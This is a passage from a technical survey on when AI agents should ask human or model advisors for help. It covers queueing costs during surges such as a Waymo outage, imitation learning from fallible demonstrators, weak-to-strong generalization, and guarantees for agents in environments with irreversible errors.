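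Invented figures show how quickly simultaneous requests can overwhelm a team. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 50 requests a minute, enough to occupy 25 assistants, so a team of 70 has spare capacity. If 1,000 cars ask within the same few seconds, the 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute, and the last car waits about seven minutes. If the unfamiliar scene doubles the time per answer, the wait rises to about 14 minutes.

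While the car waits for an answer, it is already carrying out a fallback, usually standing still, so the expected loss from asking includes the loss from stopping for that long. Suppose a car is 80% sure that it can safely cross a dark junction. With the coding model's rates and the losses used above, acting alone has an expected loss of 20, and asking has one of about 17 before counting the wait. If each minute at the junction adds 1, asking stops being worthwhile after a little more than three minutes. A confirmation check that makes sense on a normal day can therefore be a mistake during a blackout, when answers take longer, even if the car's confidence and the assistant's skill are unchanged.

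### Putting the queue into the asking rule

The October 2026 paper *To Defer or Not to Defer?* adds waiting time to the decision. In its model, a system pays for each wrong answer it accepts from a language model, for each question it sends to human experts instead, and, in each round, for every question waiting in their queue. The best policy sends a question to the experts only when

(1 − b)L > γ + W(n).

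The left side is the expected loss from an error if the model answers alone. W(n) is the expected increase in later losses from adding one more question when n are already waiting, and it also depends on how much time is left. The rule is Chow's rule when W(n) is zero, and otherwise adds a penalty for asking that rises and falls with the length of the queue.

Take L = 100 and γ = 5 again. Suppose each waiting question costs 1 per round, the experts finish one question in half of all rounds, and no more questions will arrive. If n questions are already waiting, a new one adds 2n + 1 to the waiting cost on average. With an empty queue, the model should ask if it is less than 94% sure. This threshold falls to 54% with 20 questions waiting and to 14% with 40. With 47 or more, the model should never ask. Earlier in the day the added cost is generally higher, because a new question also delays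 those that arrive after it, so a model that counted only its own question's wait would ask too often.

The paper also proposes an algorithm for a system that doesn't yet know how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence. Because only the experts' answers reveal the model's errors, early overconfidence could persist. The algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which makes it ask the experts more often at first. Over T rounds with K levels of confidence, its extra loss compared with a policy that knew the accuracies from the start grows roughly no faster than √(KT). In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next round, but was essential for keeping losses low when they were slower.

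All this assumes that the experts are always right. To allow for mistakes, we can replace the left side of the rule with the gain from following an imperfect advisor:

L[(1 − b)q0 − b(1 − q1)] > γ + W(n).

At b = 0.3, a perfect expert would be worth asking with up to 31 questions waiting. With the coding model's rates, the limit is 15. If the agent also has a fallback with a loss of 60, it should ask with up to 10 questions waiting and fall back when the queue is longer. If the fallback's loss is 20, the agent shouldn't ask even when the queue is empty.

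The model assumes that at most one question arrives per round and that each is independent of the last. This fits a busy office better than a blackout, where one request is a sign that many more are coming. A rule designed for normal traffic will respond as the queue grows, but it will underestimate how long the queue is about to become. A designer could raise W(n) as soon as several agents ask about the same kind of scene within a minute.

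### Preparing for the next surge

The simplest remedy for a surge is more advisors, but a team large enough for the worst hour would have little to do the rest of the time. In the invented example, answering all 1,000 cars within a minute would take 500 assistants instead of 70. On-call staff could reduce the expense, though they need time to log in and may have less practice. Putting urgent requests first is quicker, and it keeps a car blocking an ambulance from waiting behind one parked at the curb.

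One assistant could also answer the same question for every car in an area. This would remove most of the queue, but a single wrong answer would then reach the whole fleet. Letting 1,000 cars proceed should require much stronger evidence than letting one proceed.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. After the outage, it began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this is safe depends on how often the assistants had been preventing mistakes, a figure that Waymo's statement doesn't include. If the assistants would have been right to stop a car at one dark signal in 1,000, then cars crossing 7,000 dark signals without asking would make about seven bad crossings.

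Giving the cars more information about power cuts also prepares them mainly for power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, damage roads and cut connections all at once, so a convincing test would have to include a period with no assistants at all. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). It is not clear whether a surge of requests for help contributed to the gridlock.

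Limits on where the agent may operate reduce the need for advice. Waymo used them for floods as well as freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. Such limits reduce service. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the November suspension ended driverless freeway rides in five areas, and California will lift its ban only after Waymo shows that its cars reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

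Limits work best for foreseeable dangers, such as storms and planned roadworks. For sudden emergencies, Austin expects companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from major scenes. On the night of the shooting, the excluded area was much smaller and was not put in place quickly. A designer can allow for surprises by choosing the operating area based on how much harm a stopped car could do there, as well as on the agent's skill. A narrow street used by ambulances requires a more reliable agent than a road where a car can always pull over.

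The remaining option is a fallback that works with no advisor. The QR code in Austin let an officer move the car, but only with help from Waymo's staff, so the procedure could be slow during a surge and might fail without a phone signal. A control that trained responders could use on the spot would not require Waymo's staff, but the company would have to keep thieves from using it.

The agent can also plan ahead to keep a safe fallback available, stopping while it still has a good place to stop. Good drivers don't enter a railway crossing until there is room to leave it on the far side. Similarly, a car could wait before a dark junction until it is sure enough to cross without help, and a software agent could refuse to start a database change that it can't reverse.

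## Learning from an advisor who makes mistakes

An agent can store its advisor's answers and train on them so that it needs less help with similar cases later. An advisor whose actions the agent learns to imitate is called a *demonstrator*. A demonstrator's wrong answer can do lasting damage because the agent may repeat it in similar cases.

### How an agent trains on the answers it requests

Behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains the agent on recordings of an expert doing the task. These recordings contain few of the situations that the agent's own errors lead to. For example, good drivers rarely drift to the edge of the road, so a car trained only on their driving has few examples of how to steer back.

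*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method for filling this gap, and tested it on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger as a loop in which the agent acts on its own, the expert says what the agent should have done in the situations it reached, and the agent retrains on all the answers collected so far.

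Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the trained agent chooses differently from the expert on a fraction ε of them. With behavioral cloning, its total loss can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. With DAgger, the limit is about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right after it. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1%, behavioral cloning's limit is 1,000, the worst possible result. If u is 2, DAgger's limit is 2. But in a trap even the expert can't undo the error, so u could be close to 1,000, which would put DAgger's limit close to 1,000 too.

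Both limits compare the agent with the expert, so they don't account for the expert's own mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that DAgger's bounds depend on how well the agent can match the expert in the situations it visits, and that they don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

Answering for every situation takes a lot of the expert's time, so later versions let the agent decide when to ask. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the agent and asks when their actions differ by more than a fixed amount. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) asks in unfamiliar situations and when the agent seems unlikely to complete the task. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) lists several newer variants, most of which use other measures of the agent's uncertainty.

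In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show that these rules can be wrong about when the agent needs help. In a driving simulator, a rule based on uncertainty failed to request help when the car in front suddenly turned right, and requested it on a curve that the agent could already handle. Their rule, AIM, learns to predict where the agent's action would differ from the expert's. It did about 40% better than ThriftyDAgger on expert takeovers and learning efficiency.

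All these rules collect answers mainly where the agent is unsure, in danger or likely to disagree with the advisor. The advisor is also most likely to be wrong in those situations, for the reasons given in earlier sections, and none of the rules checks whether the advisor is right. AIM treats agreement with the advisor as mastery, so once the agent has copied a wrong action, AIM requests less help with that situation.

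Experiments can easily miss an advisor's weakness in the situations where it is asked for help. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) hands control to the expert when a model of task progress signals trouble. It tested failure detection and later learning on four simulated tasks, which the researchers chose because their expert consistently recovers from failures in them.

### A teacher that follows the student's mistakes

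An agent's errors can also make its advisor less reliable. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this effect in language models. In *on-policy distillation*, which resembles DAgger, a small student model writes its own answers and a larger teacher model grades every token (a word or part of a word). The grades are reliable only if the teacher could correctly finish the answer the student has started.

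The researchers took 85 of the student's wrong solutions to math problems that the teacher solved at least half the time from scratch. They cut each solution at several points and had the teacher finish it 16 times from each cut. The teacher was right 82% of the time from the beginning but only 29% from the last cut. The share of its attempts that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. On solutions that the student got right, the teacher's success rate never fell below 93%, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. The researchers estimate that about a third of all training tokens came at points from which the teacher rarely recovered.

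The teacher could still recognize errors. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it pointed out were real, regardless of how likely it was to finish the solution correctly, although this doesn't count errors it overlooked. The proposed method therefore has the teacher write a critique, and the student then rewrites its solution from the last error. Three quarters of the way through the remaining text, the teacher's success rate was 67% on the rewritten solutions, compared with 14% on the originals. The student's average score on six math benchmarks rose from 50.1% to 54.7%.

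The method requires knowing which solutions are wrong, and the teacher has the correct answer when it writes the critique. In rare situations, the correct answer is often unavailable. Even so, a designer could have the agent ask "What is wrong with my plan?" as well as "What should I do next?", since an advisor may be able to answer only one of them.

### How more requests make an error firmer

Suppose a car keeps meeting the same rare kind of scene, in which it should always stop. It asks for help 100 times, and the advisor wrongly answers "proceed" 60 times. If the car learns to do whatever the advisor said most often, it will proceed. With fewer requests, it might have been lucky:

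| Number of requests | Chance that most of the answers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% |

Here, more data makes the agent almost certain to learn the wrong lesson, although it normally makes an agent more accurate. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves a related result for a class of regression problems, where a student trained on biased answers doesn't reach the truth, however many answers it gets.

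The agent also becomes more confident as it receives more answers. If the designer trains ten copies of it on a handful of answers each, some will stop and others will proceed, and their disagreement will trigger a request for help. After 1,000 answers each, all ten will almost certainly proceed, and the requests will end. The error is then outside the help region, where only random audits, described in the section on measurement, are likely to find it.

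Scattered errors are much less harmful than errors that follow a pattern. If the advisor is right 40% of the time and its errors are split evenly among four different wrong actions, the right action is still the most common answer, and asking more often will help the agent find it. The remedies below depend heavily on which kind of error the advisor makes.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

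If several people have supplied answers, the agent can try to work out who is good at what. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED that does this without an answer key. It gives demonstrator i an expertise ρ between 0 and 1 in each state s, and assumes that they choose action a with probability

ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|,

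where π* is the best policy and |A| is the number of possible actions. An expert with ρ = 1 follows the best policy, and someone with ρ = 0 picks at random. The expertise depends on which skills the state requires and how good the demonstrator is at each. ILEED estimates the policy, the required skills and the demonstrators' abilities together, choosing the values that make the recorded actions most likely.

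ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. In the experiment most relevant here, three simulated demonstrators were each expert at one of three small grid-world tasks. On the other two tasks, they acted correctly 10% of the time and randomly otherwise. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.58, and the policy that ILEED learned from all three earned 0.80. When all three were expert at every task, they earned 0.94 and ILEED earned 0.89. Only the grid-world experiment needed skill estimates for each state. In the others, a single skill level per demonstrator worked just as well.

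The formula treats every mistake as a random choice, so with two actions a demonstrator can never be wrong more than half the time. The best fit to the 60 "proceed" answers in the example above is that proceeding is correct and the advisor's expertise is 0.2, since 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. ILEED would then teach the car to proceed every time.

Adding demonstrators does not always correct this. Suppose one says "stop" 95% of the time, two others say "proceed" 80% of the time, and all three answer equally often. If ILEED can fit their expertise freely in this state, the explanation that best fits their answers is that stopping is right and the other two are guessing. If those two say "proceed" 90% of the time, the best explanation is that proceeding is right. ILEED in effect infers skill from consistency, so it will rate people who have all learned the same wrong rule as experts.

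Even when errors are random, skill and policy can be hard to tell apart. A demonstrator who stops in 70% of cases could have an expertise of 0.4 when the best policy is to always stop, or 0.5 when the best policy is to stop 90% of the time. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the right policy can be recovered under three conditions. The skills each state requires must be known. Each state's skill requirements must be a weighted combination of other states' requirements, so that behavior in those states limits how skilled the demonstrator can be in this one. There must also be no alternative set of expertise levels that happens to fit every demonstrator, a coincidence that becomes less likely as the number of demonstrators grows.

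A rare case that requires its own skill fails the condition about combining other states. The analysis also assumes that every demonstrator has some chance of visiting every state. Beliaev and colleagues ensured this in the three-task experiment by letting demonstrators who failed one task go on to the next, but a demonstrator caught in a real trap cannot go on, so there is no next task to record.

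### Learning from rankings

People can often tell a good performance from a bad one even if they couldn't do better themselves. T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues published in 2019, uses this ability. Someone ranks a set of imperfect demonstrations, and a neural network learns a reward function that gives better demonstrations a higher total. If two demonstrations have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that the second ranks higher is

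exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The agent then practices by trial and error to maximize the learned reward. It can outperform every demonstration by doing more of what distinguishes the better ones from the worse ones. On Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. A later version, D-REX, makes its own rankings by adding increasing random noise to a copied policy and assuming that noisier runs are worse.

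Beliaev and colleagues point out that these methods have to train in the environment itself, while ILEED needs only recordings. Adding noise to a real car's driving near a school bus would be unacceptable, but the methods can train in a simulator if it reproduces the rare danger correctly.

The person ranking the demonstrations may also share the demonstrators' blind spot. Someone who overlooks a school bus's stop arm will prefer the run that passed the bus, because it arrived sooner. An agent that extrapolates from such rankings could learn to pass stopped buses more readily than the demonstrators did.

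### What silence means

A human who watches the agent and takes over when necessary provides two kinds of evidence, the corrections and their timing. HG-DAgger trains on the corrections. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, also use the periods when the human does nothing. In their model, the probability that a human with a preferred action a takes over in state s is

Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) − c).

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the human's action, Q̄(s) is the average value of what the human expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the human doesn't intervene, the robot's action was probably good enough.

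After 15 practice episodes, MILE had the best or joint-best results on four simulated tasks. The "humans" in these tests were expert programs that took over according to MILE's own formula, so the results don't show how well it works with supervisors who overlook dangers.

A supervisor's silence can badly mislead a robot if the supervisor isn't paying attention. Suppose c is 1 and a dangerous robot action is 3 units worse than the human's. An attentive supervisor then takes over with probability Φ(2), or about 98%. If the robot's action is just as good as the human's, the probability is Φ(−1), or about 16%. A robot that gives its action a 50% chance of being dangerous, and assumes the supervisor is attentive, would lower that estimate to under 3% if nobody intervened. But if supervisors fail to act as often as the drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment did (21 of 76), the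 robot should lower its estimate only to about 25%.

RLIF, another method, penalizes the agent whenever a human takes over and gives it no reward or penalty otherwise, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. A clumsy correction matters less here because the penalty doesn't depend on what the human does next. But a danger the human overlooks brings no penalty. RLIF also needs a lot of practice, and its results were unreliable with the small amounts of data in Korkmaz and Bıyık's tests.

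### Learning from outcomes

An agent that sees the results of its actions can find out where its teacher is wrong. A common approach is to imitate first and then improve by trial and error, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did. Losing a practice game of Go does no lasting harm, so AlphaGo could test moves that the human players it imitated would have advised against.

When harm is rare, an advisor's mistake can look correct from its outcomes. Suppose passing a stopped school bus injures a child once in 1,000 times and otherwise saves a minute. After 200 passes, there is an 82% chance that nobody has been hurt, and the advisor who said "proceed" appears to have been right. The designer can avoid this by penalizing the violation itself instead of waiting for an injury, but only for dangers someone has anticipated.

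### When the teacher knows more than the agent

A teacher who always makes the right choice can still be a bad example to imitate. Weihs, Jain and colleagues demonstrate this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the version with four doors, the first opens only with a code and is worth 1. One of the other three is worth 2 and the remaining two are worth −2, and their positions change every game. The teacher knows where the good door is and always opens it. The student can't see which door is good, so by imitating the teacher it learns to pick one of those three at random, for an average of −0.67. It would do better to learn the code and collect 1 every time.

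An imitator generally learns the average of what its teacher does across all the situations that look the same to the imitator. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*. For example, an assistant might use a bus-tracking app to advise a car that has no access to the app. In 100 scenes that look identical to the car, the assistant correctly says "stop" 30 times and "proceed" 70 times. A car that copies the more common answer will wrongly pass a bus 30 times. If that is far worse than waiting, the car should stop in all 100 scenes or keep asking.

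Language models can have the same problem. *VISTA* (2026) describes a teacher that sees a reference solution while grading a student that sees only the problem. The teacher may favor a step that makes sense only to someone who knows the solution, and give a low grade to a reasonable step that the student could have found.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, trains a second imitator to predict the teacher's actions from what the student can see. The student imitates the teacher where these predictions are accurate and learns from rewards where they aren't. The weight on imitation is e^(−αd), where d is the difference between the teacher's choice and the prediction, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows. On 13 tasks, ADVISOR outperformed imitation alone, reward learning alone and standard combinations of the two.

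ADVISOR requires trial and error in exactly the situations where the student lacks information, so it is unsuitable where there is a real trap. It also can't detect a teacher who always makes the same mistake, because such a teacher is easy to predict and the student therefore gives imitation nearly full weight. Giving the agent the app is simpler, if the designer can do it.

### Using "I don't know" to find the boundary

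*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) shows that an advisor's abstentions can be more informative than its answers. The advisor can answer wrongly or abstain, and does both more often near the boundary where the correct answer changes. Suppose a car must stop for a school bus once the bus's stop arm has swung out past some point θ, on a scale from 0 (folded) to 1 (fully extended). The agent wants to find θ by asking the advisor whether the car must stop for arms in different positions.

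The agent repeatedly asks the labeler about three positions, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Suppose θ is 0.3 and the labeler abstains with probability 1 − √|x − 0.3| at position x. The labeler then abstains on 78% of questions at 0.25, 55% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.75. Once the agent has enough responses to be confident that abstentions are more common at 0.5 than at 0.75, it can conclude that θ is closer to 0.5 than to 0.75. It discards everything above 0.75 and repeats the process on the remaining interval. About 14 rounds are enough to locate θ to within 0.01.

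The algorithm also compares the numbers of "stop" and "proceed" answers, and shrinks the interval as soon as either comparison is conclusive. The number of questions depends on which comparison does most of the work. Let f(Δ) be the labeler's chance of answering at distance Δ from the boundary, and let ε be the desired precision. If abstentions rise steadily enough toward the boundary, the number of questions grows as

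1/f(ε/2).

If the agent has to rely on the answers themselves, the number grows as

ε^(−2β)/f(ε/2),

where β describes how the answers turn into coin flips near the boundary. In the example, f(Δ) = √Δ. With ε = 0.01 and β = 1, the formulas give about 14 and 141,000. Both leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the real numbers would be larger, but the ratio shows how valuable honest hesitation can be. If the labeler instead abstained on 68% of questions everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, abstentions would reveal nothing about where in that range the boundary is.

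Several conditions limit this method's use for rare cases. The agent must be able to ask about any situation it likes, which in practice probably means simulated scenes. The number of questions also rises quickly with the number of relevant features. With three features and a fairly smooth boundary (γ = 2 in the paper's measure of smoothness), the bound in the example rises from 14 to about 4,200.

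The labeler's answers must also be right at least half the time at every point, which rules out the advisor who was wrong in 60 of 100 cases. An agent could ignore such an advisor's answers and use only the abstentions, but these can mislead it too, because people hesitate near where they believe the boundary is. If an assistant wrongly thinks that a half-extended arm doesn't count, abstentions will peak around the wrong position, and the agent will precisely locate that position and mistake it for the boundary.

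### What behavior alone can't reveal

All these methods assume something about how the advisor errs, such as randomly or mainly near a boundary. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why an agent trying to learn its advisor's goals can't avoid such assumptions. The paper models a person's behavior as the product of a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function.

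Suppose an assistant is asked whether a car should stop for a bus, and says "No" whenever the stop arm is partly hidden. The assistant may want cars to stop for buses but fail to notice hidden arms. Or it may want cars to pass these buses and choose its answers perfectly to achieve that. It might even want the opposite of everything its answers achieve, and always choose the answer that works most against its own goal. All these explanations predict the same answers, and watching the assistant in more situations won't decide between them.

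Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. The explanation that people would find reasonable is longer than the claim that the assistant wants exactly what happens, because it has to describe the assistant's particular blind spots. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any explanation also gives another with the opposite goal and nearly the same length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because length depends on the programming language used to write the explanation.

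For any policy the agent follows, some reward function consistent with the advisor's behavior makes the agent's loss at least half of the greatest possible loss.

The result is less discouraging for a designer who already knows the goal. The law requires cars to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, so nobody has to infer this from assistants' answers. The designer should build such knowledge in directly and use independently checked cases to identify mistaken answers.

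### Strong students with weaker teachers

As AI systems improve, their advisors will increasingly be less capable than they are. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by training strong language models on answers from weaker ones. The students often did better than their teachers, which the researchers called *weak-to-strong generalization*. GPT-4, trained on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training objective also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers.

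A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can outperform the weaker model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual explanation, that the strong model already represents the task well and the weak answers only have to bring out this ability. This explanation is more plausible for common tasks than for a situation that neither model has encountered.

A student can improve on its teacher only by failing to copy some of the teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) finds that a student that learns in a linear way filters out errors that don't fit the patterns it can represent and copies those that do. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) similarly finds that in linear regression, a student fully inherits its teacher's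 errors in whatever it learns, and the teacher's blind spots limit how good the student can get. A capable student can easily learn a simple wrong rule, such as ignoring stop arms that are partly hidden.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested whether student models copy a teacher's errors. They trained teacher models to end a list one item too early in about 20% of answers, an error the students almost never made. A training method that pushed the student toward the teacher's choice at every point raised the student's error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Another method, which graded only what the student wrote, raised it by less than 0.05 points over the same number of steps.

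The second method is safer for errors that the student never makes, because the teacher has almost nothing to reinforce. But it often only delays the problem. With training five times as long, three of eight runs for one model picked up the error. For the same model, students that made the error in 0.11% of answers at the start reached at least half the teacher's error rate within the original 42 steps. An agent that rarely makes its advisor's mistake at first could therefore end up making it often. Li and colleagues also found that testing only the model's most likely answer can miss the inherited error, so a designer should sample many answers.

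These were formatting errors on ordinary tasks, and unfamiliar cases seem to be harder still. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that when the cases changed, standard training often left the strong model worse than its weak teachers. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, and it beat alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data. It tended to give more weight to the more accurate teachers, but this helps little if all of them fail on the same rare cases.

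Another approach is to discard answers that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. In one test on general knowledge, the teacher scored 43.1% and the student scored 73.8% before training. Training on the teacher's unfiltered answers raised the student's score to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for filtered answers and 81.2% for correct answers.

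A good overall result like this can be misleading about a rare danger. With another teacher, 98% of the general-knowledge answers that passed the filter were correct. If 5,000 answers pass at that rate, 100 are wrong, and those could include all 60 wrong answers about the car's rare scene. A filter that instead removes every answer about rare scenes leaves the agent untrained on them. The filter also needs correct answers from a related set of questions, works poorly when the type of task changes, and can't read a human advisor's internal activity.

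Researchers have also tried to avoid weak answers by training a model on easy cases with reliable answers, in the hope that this carries over to hard ones, or by using no answers and looking for claims that the model consistently treats as true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested both approaches under more realistic conditions. In some tests, a feature unrelated to truth stood out, such as whether a character in the prompt agreed with an answer. Others involved questions with no factual answer. In a test on detecting malicious computer commands, 99% or all of the training examples were harmless, similar to what an agent that rarely meets danger would experience. No method did reliably well on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

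*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on hard research tasks, human approval doesn't show that an answer is correct, so training on it can produce systematic errors that nobody detects.

Some independently checked answers are therefore hard to avoid. Li and Cai give an example in which two possible truths produce exactly the same teachers' answers but require opposite decisions about which teacher to trust more. Comparing the teachers doesn't help, because an error they share doesn't show up as a disagreement. The number of checked answers needed to choose among teachers depends mainly on how many differences between them remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of teachers. It doesn't depend on the size of the student's model. This result applies to linear students, and the checked answers have to come from the kind of case in question. For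 a car that meets partly hidden stop arms, a few dozen carefully investigated incidents could be more useful than thousands of extra answers from the same assistants.

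## What can be guaranteed when mistakes cannot be undone

Tests can show that an agent and its advisor have avoided disaster so far. Some researchers have tried to prove more, with theorems about agents that ask for help in environments where errors are permanent. Most of these theorems depend on assumptions about the advisor, and some require the advisor to be safe in the situations where advisors tend to be weakest.

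### Why no agent can manage alone

The "Heaven or Hell" problem, introduced at the start, shows why such theorems need assumptions. When nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the good action from the fatal one, no rule for choosing between them is safe. A more intelligent agent would have the same problem, because the data doesn't contain the information it needs.

Learning theory usually avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the environment after each attempt. Another approach keeps the traps but measures regret only from the agent's current position. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell has zero regret by this measure, since no action available there would earn more. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for such measures eventually enter every trap they encounter.

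Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) reach a similar conclusion about very general learners in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. Such an agent can never stop experimenting, because an untried sequence of actions might be the best one. Cohen and colleagues prove that, unless near-maximal reward is attainable forever, any given event will eventually either happen or become impossible for the agent to bring about. For example, the agent will eventually be either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

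An alternative agent called Mentee leaves all experiments to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks less and less over time. In a simple test environment with irreversible errors, it outperformed both its weak mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

### Why even a perfect mentor may not be enough

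Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only goal is to avoid disaster. At each step t, its action has some probability μₜ of avoiding disaster, so its chance of surviving all T steps is the product

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

The agent should survive nearly as often as its mentor would, while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps.

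When mistakes cannot be undone, the usual goal in learning theory, an average loss that shrinks toward zero, is too weak. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster at each of 10,000 steps has a small average loss, but its chance of surviving all of them is 0.99^10,000, which is effectively zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk to shrink toward zero as the number of steps T grows.

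Without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a disaster, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section provides no information about the others.

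Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing disaster. If the agent asks for help 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

The mentor's policy must have some pattern that the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known set of policies that an agent could learn if no errors were permanent. "Stop when the bus's stop arm is past a certain angle" describes such a set, with one policy for each angle. The agent can estimate the mentor's angle from a few answers and use that estimate for every bus. A set that allows any answer in any scene, regardless of the answers in other scenes, doesn't qualify.

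### Ask, copy or follow

The agent also has to judge when an old answer applies to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues represent each situation as a point in a space with n dimensions and make an assumption they call *local generalization*. If π(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, and s′ is another situation, then

|μₜ(s, π(s)) − μₜ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

The left side compares two actions taken in situation s, the mentor's action for s and the mentor's action for s′. The constant L limits how quickly the difference in risk can grow with the distance between s and s′. If L is 0.2 and two situations are 0.05 apart, using the mentor's action for one in the other changes the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point.

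Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk instead rises abruptly just above 3 mm, the assumption can hold only if the representation places the two spots far apart.

In the algorithm that Plaut and colleagues published in 2025, the agent does the following at each step:

1. It works out which action its learned policy recommends.
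2. It searches the mentor's stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that situation is farther away than a threshold r, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it follows its learned policy.

On a small random share of steps, the agent also asks for the mentor's action in order to improve the learned policy, which is a weighted vote among candidate policies. Whenever a candidate disagrees with one of these answers, the agent multiplies that candidate's weight by 1/e (about 0.37).

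The search matches both the situation and the action, so a car with 100 answers of "stop" from similar situations would still have to ask before proceeding.

The random requests limit how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and local generalization limits the extra risk from each difference to L · r. A smaller threshold r lowers the extra risk from each difference but leads to more requests, because covering an n-dimensional space takes roughly 1/rⁿ points spaced about r apart. Plaut and colleagues choose r = T^(−1/(n+1)), which makes the total extra risk about T^(−1/(2n+2)).

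The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an environment with traps. The 2025 paper proves that it can. An extra disaster can't lose more than the reward from all T steps, so multiplying the extra risk by T gives a limit on regret. The number of requests has a limit with the same exponent, and both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

For a million steps, ignoring constants, this gives:

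| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Limit on requests | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | about 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 21/22 | about 530,000 | 53% |

With ten dimensions, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls to 10% only after about 10²² steps, and a useful description of a traffic scene probably needs more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are barely better than asking at every step when there are many dimensions. They suggest that starting with recorded answers could help considerably.

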